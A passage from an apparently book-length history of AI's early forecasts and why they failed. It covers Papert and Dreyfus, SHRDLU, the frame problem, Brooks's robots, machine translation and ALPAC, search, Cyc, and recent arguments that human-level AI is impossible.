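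### Papert's reply and the chess match

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, thought the horse-race argument compared computers with a person who does not exist. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo marked as a draft, Papert (1968) pointed out that people also overlook the goldenrod, and argued that intelligent people, like machines, sometimes do worse than another intelligent person. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He objected to arguing from how thinking feels because the experience of a blue sky gives no hint that the retina is a mosaic of separate cells.

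Papert's most useful complaint was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had put checkers among the tasks that computers could handle and chess among those they mostly could not. Papert assumed plausible averages of 7 legal moves per position in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead then gives 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. The difference is huge but one of degree, and Dreyfus had not asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Papert also mocked him for writing in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, which a robot at Bell Laboratories was playing by the 1980s.

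Papert was less convincing about the state of the field. He flatly denied that it had stagnated. He argued that the pioneers of aviation had built whole aeroplanes while their successors worked on specialised problems, and that an amateur could mistake the same change in AI for a halt. But after about 1973 AI researchers themselves retreated from their early forecasts, which suggests that the halt was more than an amateur's impression.

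In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a phrase from his RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about what the sentence meant, since he had written in 1965 that *still* no program could play amateur chess, and Greenblatt's program did not yet exist. But the claim was doubtful even then, because four pages earlier he had quoted Newell, Shaw and Simon's opinion that a 1957 program had played two "passable amateur games".

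But the defence covers only that sentence. Dreyfus had also claimed that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, though for chess he called this only a practical objection. Losing one game did not refute him, because a program could beat him and still be far from master strength. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov thirty years later was much stronger evidence against him. It won largely by counting out enormous numbers of positions, which is very different from how Kasparov chose his moves. Dreyfus was apparently right that people and computers play chess differently, but he was wrong that a computer would need to play like a person to win. He also suggested that a player who picked the promising areas and left the counting to a machine would be formidable, and in 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both sides used computers.

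### SHRDLU

Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, one of Papert's doctoral students, wrote SHRDLU, a program that seemed to answer Dreyfus's objections about language. A user typed English sentences, and the program answered questions about coloured blocks and pyramids on a simulated table, moved them with a simulated robot arm, and drew the scene on a screen.

SHRDLU handled some kinds of ambiguity impressively. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid already on a block or to a block already in the box. SHRDLU interrupted its grammatical analysis to check whether there was a blue pyramid on a block, and if there wasn't, it tried the other reading. When a user said "the pyramid" and there were several, it asked which one. It could explain why it had moved a block by going back through its goals and subgoals. A user could also teach it that a "steeple"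 is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then have it build one.

Winograd's program combined a grammar of English with a database of every object and its position. He wrote the meanings of words as small procedures. "Red" was a test on a database entry, and "pick up" was a routine that first removed anything standing on the block. He could do this because he had decided in advance what the program's world contained. Nobody has a complete list of the objects in a kitchen, but his database was complete, so if it listed no green pyramid, there was none.

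The problem is clearer with words whose meaning extends beyond SHRDLU's table of blocks, such as "own". A user could tell SHRDLU that he owned the blocks that were not red, and it would then answer questions about what he owned. But it stored ownership only as a link between a person and some blocks. It had no information about selling or lending, or about how an owner reacts when somebody takes his property without permission. Programmers could add rules for all this, but those rules would involve money, promises and theft, which would need rules of their own. Armstrong and colleagues likewise say that SHRDLU could respond sensibly to "big", "red" and "block" on its table but could not have understood them in a more general environment.

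Even in its blocks world, SHRDLU was less reliable than its fame suggests. In an interview about twenty years later, Winograd said that he had worked through the famous published dialogue line by line, and that the program had only some chance of answering a question outside it. He recalled being under pressure to produce something he could demonstrate, but not to make a program that other people could use.

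Winograd went on to look for richer ways to represent knowledge, and eventually gave up on the approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that people understand words against a background of shared practices that nobody can spell out completely, while a program has only what its designer made explicit. He had come to agree with much of what Dreyfus said, and he turned to designing computers as tools for people. His change of mind carries more weight than an outsider's criticism, since he had written the most admired program of its kind and had good reason to want it to grow. But like Dreyfus, he drew conclusions about what no computer could achieve, and his experience with SHRDLU is evidence only of what he could not achieve with hand-written rules.

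### The frame problem

In 1969, McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes described a difficulty for programs that use logic to reason about a changing world. Suppose a program is given the facts that block B is on block A, that A is red and that the lamp is on, along with a rule that a block moved to the table will afterwards be on the table. The program cannot deduce from these alone that A is still red after it moves B to the table.

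Any person would say yes, but this does not follow from the program's only rule, which covers the position of the block it moves. The program needs a second rule stating that moving a block does not change any colours, and a third for the lamp. With 50 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, a programmer may have to write nearly 5,000 such rules, almost all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

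An obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless there is a rule for changing it. SHRDLU in effect did this when it moved a block, updating that block's database entry and leaving the others alone. This is enough when each action has a few known effects. But if someone carries off a tray with a cup of tea on it, the cup moves too, and if they trip, the carpet gets wet. The side effects depend on what else is in the room, and whoever writes the rules has to foresee them all. By the 1990s logicians had largely solved the technical problem by finding compact ways to state what an action changes and what it leaves alone.

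Philosophers also gave the name "frame problem" to the broader question of how anyone knows which of their beliefs matter to what they are doing without going through them all. In 1984 Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. Its designers have taught it to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. Dreyfus's horse race example, written four years before the frame problem was named, raises the same question. A compact notation does not help the bettor much, because he still has to pick out the goldenrod from everything else he knows about horses.

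### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon did not accept that the formalism was at fault. In a lecture published in 1976, they argued that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system contains physical patterns that stand for things. It combines them into larger expressions, which it can create, copy, change and destroy. A digital computer is an example, and in their view so is a human being. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to be generally intelligent.

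Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim, comparable to the theory that living things are made of cells. They cited the variety of tasks that symbolic programs had performed, the experiments that compared programs with people, and the lack of any rival account that explained in detail how intelligent action comes about. In 1976 the lack of a rival was a serious argument. But a disappointing program can never refute the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, because its defenders can always reply that the program was too small or badly organised. Building a system on different principles and seeing whether it did better would be more informative.

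### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took his doctorate in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford and then worked at MIT on how to move a robot arm without hitting anything. In the interview *The Deep Question*, Brooks (1997) recalled that the calculations had become unmanageable, even though an insect can fly and navigate with a hundred thousand neurons. The few mobile robots of the time used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then followed the plan almost blindly. They computed for fifteen minutes, moved a couple of feet and computed again. This worked only if nothing in the room had moved in the meantime.

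Brooks set out his alternative in several papers, the best known being *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He built his robots in layers, each with its own short path from sensing to action. In an early robot, the lowest layer connected distance sensors to the motors so that the robot moved away from anything close. This layer worked by itself, and Brooks left it in place when he added a second, which chose a new random direction about every ten seconds. A third layer looked for distant places and steered the robot towards them, overriding the random directions, while the lowest layer kept avoiding obstacles. No layer used a central map or plan. Brooks compared this layering to evolution, which adds new circuits to an animal that already works.

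A robot like this largely escapes the frame problem, because it uses the world as its own best model, as Brooks put it, and keeps no description of the room that could go out of date. If someone moves a chair, the sensors detect it in its new place.

On its first day, Brooks's first robot wandered around without hitting anything and avoided people who walked up to it. Two senior roboticists at his first talk on the subject asked each other why he was throwing away his career. A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something came between the fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand had closed, so a person could hand it a can although nobody had programmed it to accept one. In 1997 Brooks said that the Pathfinder mission on Mars used his kind of control at the lowest level. He also predicted that the approach would reach consumer products,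 by way of toys, within a very few years. That forecast held up reasonably well, since iRobot, which he had co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002.

But all these robots responded to what they could sense at the time. In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, a 1991 reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that much of what people do requires concepts, because it depends on things they cannot currently perceive. Someone who plans next week's shopping or wonders what a colleague will think cannot use the world as its own model, because they cannot sense next week or the colleague's thoughts. By Brooks's account, most roboticists compromised by adopting his methods at the lower level and keeping a conventional AI system above it to adjust the robot's behaviour. He thought they did so because they were familiar with the old methods, and he wanted to do without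 the upper level altogether.

### Cog

Brooks's main attempt to do this for human abilities was Cog, which he and his colleagues at MIT began in 1993. Cog had a human-sized head, arms and torso but no legs. Brooks hoped that a robot with a humanlike body would develop humanlike abilities through contact with people, somewhat as a child does.

By 1997 Cog could turn its eyes towards a sound and then move its head to follow. This made it seem eerily human, even to the students who had designed it and knew how simple it was. On one videotape Cog and the graduate student Cynthia Ferrell appear to take turns picking up a whiteboard eraser and putting it down. Nobody had programmed Cog to take turns. Ferrell had unconsciously fitted her movements to the robot's, and Brooks compared her to a mother who draws a child into games it cannot yet play alone. A child learns the game this way, but Brooks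 did not claim that Cog had learned to take turns. His example shows how easily an observer can credit a robot with an ability that its human partner is supplying.

In later years Cog could reach for objects, turn a crank and poke at things to find out which parts of a scene moved together. These remained separate skills, and Cog never developed anything like a small child's speech or general understanding. Work on the robot ended around 2003, and it went to the MIT Museum.

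Cog makes it harder to blame the early failures on symbolic AI alone. Brooks had given up the central model and the explicit plan, which went a long way towards meeting Dreyfus's objections, but his project also fell far short of his hopes. Critics could reply that he had merely found another wrong formalism, and the later success of neural networks gives that reply some support. But if every disappointing system counts as a wrong formalism, the explanation can't be tested. Critics can make it testable only by saying in advance which kind of system will do better, and at what.

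In 1997, while Cog was still in progress, Brooks said that no artificial system modelled on living things came close to them in robustness or performance, and he wondered whether researchers were missing a concept. He meant an idea like computation, not new physics or a vital force. One could have explained computation to a mathematician of the late nineteenth century in two or three days, but nobody had the idea until Turing. By 2001 he listed a missing concept alongside less exciting possible explanations, such as too little computing power.

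## The view that the phenomena were more complex than anyone supposed

Brooks's missing concept would explain why such different systems all stalled, but researchers may instead have had far more to describe than anyone had supposed. If seeing, translating or everyday reasoning depends on millions of facts or an enormous number of cases, as some people believed even before AI was a field, even a researcher with a sound method will miss a ten-year deadline.

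On 20 September 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design some of the first electronic computers, gave a lecture in Pasadena, California, comparing computers with brains. In the published version, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he discusses a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised nerve cells. Each cell fires if it receives enough stimulating signals at once and no inhibiting signal. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a finite network of these cells can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann concluded that nobody could any longer describe an ability precisely and then claim that no mechanism could have it. But the theorem did not establish how large the network would have to be, or whether every kind of behaviour can be put into words.

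Von Neumann thought it was possible to describe any single piece of behaviour, such as recognising a triangle with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with only some shading to mark the inside. Each addition makes the description longer, and its boundaries stay vague. Recognising triangles is in turn a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann saw no basis for saying whether a description of that ability would fill thousands of volumes or millions. The simplest description might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain, in which case an engineer's written rules for seeing would be longer than a description of the wiring. Few people expected an ability they use without effort to be so hard to describe, a contrast that later became known as Moravec's paradox.

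Von Neumann offered this as a possibility, without measurements to support it. His pessimism about complexity was sometimes wrong. In the same lecture, he thought it unlikely that anyone could build machines much more complex than those of 1948 without a very advanced theory of automata and information. Engineers now put billions of switches on a chip, arguably still without the general theory he was asking for.

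Shannon remarked in 1961 that a machine can imitate only what people can describe exactly. He had signed the Dartmouth conjecture that such descriptions are possible, but his remark highlights how few had been written. An exact description can also exist without a person writing it, as with a trained neural network, which is a long list of connection strengths.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program in New York that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in more than sixty sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Newspapers reported the demonstration on their front pages the next day. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that the program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings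 separately.

The rules used numbered tags in the dictionary. The Russian preposition *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its entry carried the tag 141, which made the program go back and look for a 241 or a 242. The program printed "about" if it found 241 and "of" if it found 242. *Nauka*, "science", carried 242, so *nauka o* came out as "science of".

The head of the project, Leon Dostert, had organised simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, which many people had expected to fail. He admitted that machines could not yet turn a Russian book into an English one, but forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" they might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general would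 need up to a hundred rules.

Dostert expected the vocabulary to grow eightyfold and the rules only about seventeenfold. This would be reasonable if the rules dealt only with grammar, since a language has far more words than constructions. But the translation of *o* depends on the noun before it, so somebody had to decide which tag each noun needed. Every new word with several meanings requires more such decisions about its possible neighbours. The 250 items of the demonstration form about 31,000 pairs, whereas 20,000 words form about 200 million. Somebody has to find the pairs that cause trouble, although most do not.

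Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had started work on machine translation at MIT in 1951 and went back to visit most of the American research centres in late 1958. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on the subject full-time, at a cost of about three million dollars a year, up from about three people and ten thousand dollars in 1952. He thought that his colleagues had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that this early progress had misled them into believing a working system was imminent.

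The best-known part of Bar-Hillel's (1960) survey is an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Its example is a short text in which a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen may be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make this choice.

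Many researchers hoped to settle such cases by looking at the surrounding words. The mathematician Warren Weaver had argued, in a 1949 memorandum that did much to start the field, that enough neighbouring words will always fix the meaning of the word in the middle. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader, who uses knowledge that is not in the text. A program that relies only on the word "inkstand" appearing near "pen" will choose the writing tool both in "The pen was in the inkstand", where that is correct, and in "The inkstand was in the pen", where it is wrong.

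When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why the machine could not be given the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he thought hardly worth discussing. People know infinitely many facts, he argued. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. This part of the argument is weak, because one rule of arithmetic produces all these facts as needed. His better point was that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

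Bar-Hillel also explained why his colleagues thought they were nearly finished. A Russian sentence of twenty words might start with tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 renderings (3⁴) remain. The program seems to have done almost the whole job, but choosing the right options for those four words may require knowledge of the world. He called this mistaken impression the "80% fallacy" and expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four fifths.

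In April 1964 the American agencies funding this research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, chaired by John Pierce, who had remained unconvinced in 1961. Its report, ALPAC (1966), concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project had still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In a test with physics texts, people reading uncorrected machine output were 21 per cent slower and had 29 per cent lower comprehension than readers of human translations.

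The committee printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Russian for guinea pigs literally means "little sea pigs", and one program translated it as "maritime piglets". Another rendered cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A third often printed alternative translations for the reader to choose between, so its list of plants included "onion/bow". The committee noted that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration were easier to read than any of these translations, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

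Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the report's comparison of the Georgetown program with later systems a major flaw. The Georgetown team had built its program for a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate a text for which nobody had prepared them. Hutchins's objection is fair as a judgement of the engineers, but the same difference explains why Dostert's forecast failed, since he had extrapolated from prepared sentences to unprepared ones. Pierce himself wrote that miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive".

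ALPAC also found plenty of translators, so its case against machine translation was partly economic. It estimated that the government had spent about 20 million dollars on it, though Hutchins thinks 12 or 13 million is closer. Some large projects had already lost their funding before the report came out. By the following year, according to Nelson (1967), only a few American institutions still had projects, and Hutchins says substantial government funding stopped for about twenty years.

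Usable translation came first in narrow fields. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins, whose sentences are almost as predictable as those of 1954. General translation improved greatly once researchers stopped writing most of the rules by hand. In the late 1980s a group at IBM began using the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament to estimate how words in the two languages correspond. Google built its free translation service on similar statistical methods in 2006 and switched to neural networks in 2016. More recently, large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, have become some of the best translators.

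WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has annotators judge human and machine translations of the same texts. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it came first in none of three. The next year the organisers deliberately chose harder texts, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group for only six of fifteen pairs. These human translations are not the best that people can do, since Kim and colleagues found that annotators marked errors in 19 to 87 per cent of their segments, depending on the language pair. Still, the results refute the prediction in Bar-Hillel (1962) that unaided machines would never approach qualified translators, even on scientific texts.

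Kocmi and colleagues list non-standard language, specialist terms and grammatical gender among the remaining weaknesses of machine translation. WMT (2025) warns that a fluent translation can be seriously misleading when the translations around it seem perfect. Bar-Hillel worried about this in 1960, when some groups would accept smooth output that was correct about 95 per cent of the time.

Dostert underestimated how much knowledge translation takes and how many of its decisions depend on other words. A critic of the formalism can reply that this complexity was unmanageable only because people were trying to write it all down. Current language models easily handle examples like the box in the pen, although nobody listed the sizes of toy boxes for them. Bar-Hillel partly anticipated this. He did not believe that machines unable to learn would ever consistently translate well, though he also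 warned his colleagues against expecting too much from statistics. But the learned systems needed billions of words of text, far more than any computer of the 1950s could store, so Dostert would probably have missed his deadline even with the better formalism.

### Search and the combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had not worked in AI, to assess the field and help the council decide what to fund. In his 1973 report, he wrote that most researchers were disappointed with what they had achieved. He gave one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. He thought it also affected a program's store of knowledge, because the number of ways to combine items grows much faster than the number of items. In his view, programs did well only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject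 to guide the search. Even with such help, chess programs played no better than an experienced amateur at an English county club.

The arithmetic shows why faster machines were little help. If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it has to examine *b*ᵈ sequences. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, and one step is a move by one side. Looking four steps ahead then means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. Five steps take 52.5 million and six take 1.8 billion. A machine that can examine *N* sequences in the time available therefore reaches a depth of

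*d* = log *N* / log *b*

A machine that is ten times as fast can examine 10*N* sequences. The extra depth is

log 10*N* / log *b* − log *N* / log *b* = log 10 / log *b*

With logarithms to base 10 and *b* = 35, this is 1/1.54, or about 0.65. The tenfold faster machine therefore gains less than one step, however fast the old machine was, and a machine a million times as fast gains fewer than four. If computers double in speed every two years, chess programmers who rely on speed alone gain one step about every ten years.

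Rules of thumb help much more, but they can also give a false impression of progress. Suppose a rule lets a program safely ignore four fifths of the moves, leaving 7 choices at each step instead of 35. A five-step search shrinks from 52.5 million sequences to fewer than 17,000, but a twenty-step search still involves 7²⁰, or about 80 million billion. Discarding a fixed share of the choices delays the explosion in sequences but does not prevent it. A researcher who tested such a rule only on short problems could easily believe that longer ones would need just a bit more work.

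McCarthy debated Lighthill on television in 1973, alongside Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory, and published a reply the following year. Lighthill had divided the field into automation, the study of the brain, and robot-building as a bridge between the two. McCarthy objected that this left out the main scientific work of AI, the study of problem solving itself, whether by people or machines. But he also wrote that much of the field's work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody makes a computer do something new and announces it without examining what made it possible.

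McCarthy had known about the combinatorial explosion since Dartmouth, but he still misjudged its size. In 1968 he and Michie each bet the Scottish chess master David Levy £250 that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won in 1978. After Lighthill's report, British support for AI shrank to a few universities.

By the end of the 1950s several researchers, including McCarthy, had thought of what is now called alpha-beta pruning, which can greatly reduce the number of cases a program must examine. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning a queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other answers, because one good answer is enough to make the move bad. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs only about 2 × *b*^(*d*/2) sequences to reach the same decision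 as a full search. For eight steps in chess, this is 3 million instead of 2.25 trillion. Pruning also increases the benefit of faster hardware, so that a tenfold faster machine can search about 1.3 steps further.

Even with pruning, the number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth. Deep Blue needed both pruning and a speed of about 200 million positions per second to look roughly twelve steps ahead. In Go, where a player often has around 250 legal moves, this kind of search never came close to beating the best players. Programs beat them only in 2016, using trained networks to pick out the moves worth examining.

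Researchers had known from the start that the number of cases would explode, so they mainly underestimated how good the rules of thumb would have to be. In chess and Go, better methods made that number manageable, which supports the objection that the formalism was at fault. But in these games a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from who wins. A program that plans a journey or interprets a story cannot check its guesses as easily.

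### Common-sense knowledge and Cyc

McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs would need common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts and expectations that people use without stating them. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write this knowledge down. His project, Cyc, began at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American computer companies had founded partly in response to Japan's plan for intelligent computers. Lenat thought expert systems failed so abruptly because they had no general knowledge to fall back on. He liked to give the example of a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car.

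In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work, and he planned a project of about ten years. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to read ordinary texts and learn the rest mostly from them, with people available to answer its questions. This forecast is unusually easy to test because he specified the amount of knowledge, the work required and the expected result.

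His staff took sentences from newspapers and reference books and asked what the writers had assumed every reader knew. If an article says that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened, the reader understands that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. No encyclopedia explains that dead people do not grieve, or that people are sad only about events they know about or believe happened. The staff wrote such facts in a formal language based on logic, so a program could combine them and draw conclusions.

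These facts interfered with one another more than the staff had expected. In one often-told incident, Cyc had been told that people have no electrical parts and that a man named Fred was shaving with an electric razor. It treated Fred and his razor as a single object while he was shaving, and asked whether this object was still a person. Other facts are true only in some settings. There are no vampires, but a program that answers questions about *Dracula* has to reason as if there were. By the early 1990s the team had given up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and had divided it into contexts, each with its own assumptions. Somebody then had to decide which context applied to a question and which facts could pass from one context to another.

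After four decades, Cyc held about 30 million statements and had taken some 2,000 person-years and cost about $200 million. The amount of knowledge was 120 times the 1986 estimate, while the work was less than six times the estimate. The first ratio is rough because many of the later statements are simple facts, which take much less work than general rules. Even so, Lenat seems to have misjudged the amount of knowledge much more than the speed at which his staff could enter it.

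Cyc produced something useful. Lenat took it out of the consortium in the mid-1990s and founded a company, Cycorp, that has supported itself with commercial and government contracts. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped medical researchers turn questions in English into searches of patient records. But it never began to learn most of its knowledge from ordinary texts. Outsiders have also struggled to judge how much common sense it has. In 2015 the AI researchers Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its abilities.

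Cyc also ran into Lighthill's problem. A conclusion may depend on any three of 30 million statements, and there are about 2.7 × 10²² ways to choose three if the order matters. A general method for logical proof is hopeless at this size. Cyc's engineers therefore added more than a thousand reasoning modules, each for a particular kind of question. Each module is more knowledge that a person had to supply, in this case about how to use the rest.

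Followers of Dreyfus would say that common sense is mostly a skill, like knowing how close to stand to a stranger, and that no list of statements, however long, could capture it. Supporters of learned systems raise the more practical objection that language models have absorbed a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone entering it by hand.

Lenat's estimate counts against the simplest version of the complexity view, in which a program needs only enough facts to start learning for itself. He estimated 250,000 rules, and Cyc passed that number many times over without reaching that point. He could reply that the true threshold is higher, but he could say the same after 300 million statements.

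## Whether complexity is a barrier in principle

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can obtain the mathematical models it would need. They think the extra facts and time that Lenat's supporters could always ask for would never be enough. If they are right, any date Simon and Good chose would have been wrong, however late.

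### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith call systems "complex" when explicit equations cannot capture them, because these systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and respond differently to the same event in different contexts. The weather and all living things are complex in this sense. A mechanical watch is only complicated, because a few fixed equations describe how its parts move.

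In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) again argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. In their view, mathematics can describe such systems only in part, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer, however fast, can reproduce such a system's behaviour without an adequate model, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. Von Neumann had feared that a description of human vision might fill millions of volumes, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think that no adequate description of the mind can be obtained at all. They call themselves strict materialists and do not appeal to a soul or to anything else outside physics.

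Learned systems seem to escape this argument, because nobody has to write the model by hand. Landgrebe and Smith answer with a point from statistics. During training, a program *f* gets *n* examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, and the training procedure adjusts the program to reduce its average error:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here ℓ measures how bad each wrong answer is. Engineers hope the error on new cases will be about as small. The usual theory supports this hope only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition because it is non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average over one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories.

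They illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is equally likely to grow by half or to shrink by 40 per cent. The average gain is 5 per cent a round, so players who start with $100 have an average of about $13,000 after 100 rounds. The average is that high because a few players win enormous amounts. A typical player wins 50 rounds and loses 50. Each pair of a win and a loss multiplies the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so after 50 pairs the player has about 50 cents.

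The gamble shows how misleading an average can be, but it is easy to model because its whole rule fits in one sentence. A program trained on many players' records could learn the odds, which would be the same for the next player. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack recurring patterns. So non-ergodicity alone does not establish their conclusion, which depends on this lack of patterns. Human life is at least partly regular, or children could not learn a language from the sentences they happen to hear. If new cases do differ from old ones, the theory stops guaranteeing success but does not rule it out. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation.

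### Building without a model of the original

The argument also assumes that whoever builds an intelligent machine must first model a human being. Algorithms do implement mathematical models, if any exact set of rules counts as a model. But a pocket calculator implements a model of addition, and nobody needed a model of a bookkeeper's brain to build it. Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about mathematics concern models of the organism, so they have to show that a machine with human abilities would need such a model.

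Replicating a mechanism means building something that works internally the way the original does, whereas replicating its performance only requires something that does the same job, by any means. Deep Blue matched Kasparov's performance at chess without anyone modelling how he thought.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can at best partially emulate the human mind, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. The comparison is reasonable if the goal is to predict what a particular person will do next. But a machine can sometimes produce the same result as a natural system without emulating it. For example, an engineer can design a sprinkler to water a field without modelling a cloud.

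Landgrebe and Smith would answer that conversation and adapting to new situations are much more like the weather than like watering a field. They argue that such abilities need the whole system, and point out that drugs and brain diseases can damage thinking by disturbing only part of it. This is good evidence that a human brain needs its parts. But a petrol car also stops when its fuel pump fails, and an electric car runs without one, so the damage is poor evidence that every intelligent system needs the same parts as a brain.

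Evolution also produced intelligent brains without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that evolution worked with living tissue, while a computer can only execute algorithms. But training, like evolution, searches for a working system without anyone having to understand the result. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models that get syntax mostly right. We therefore need experiments to find out how capable such partial models can become, since we can't deduce it from a general statement about complex systems.

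Some opponents of Landgrebe and Smith revive the argument from physics that Dreyfus had faced. They base it on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. These are good answers to anyone who thinks such a simulation is feasible. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict its changing environment, but it would not have to, because the original brain can't either.

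They also grant that a brain may be simulable in principle even if nobody can ever get the data. They are therefore defending a forecast that no future scientist will find adequate models, by hand or by training. That forecast has no deadline and is at least as hard to justify as Simon's ten-year forecasts.

### A proof about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can use machine learning to find, in a realistic time, a program that behaves as people do. Such a theorem would be much stronger than a forecast. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they grant for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so that such a program could exist.

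The proof gives an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples from a distribution *D* of human behaviour, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person did in it. A situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible situations. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains those that would be human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, that satisfies

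Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of pure guessing. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(*n*). This margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method may also fail often, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these weak requirements so that a proof of difficulty would also cover the harder job of imitating people well.

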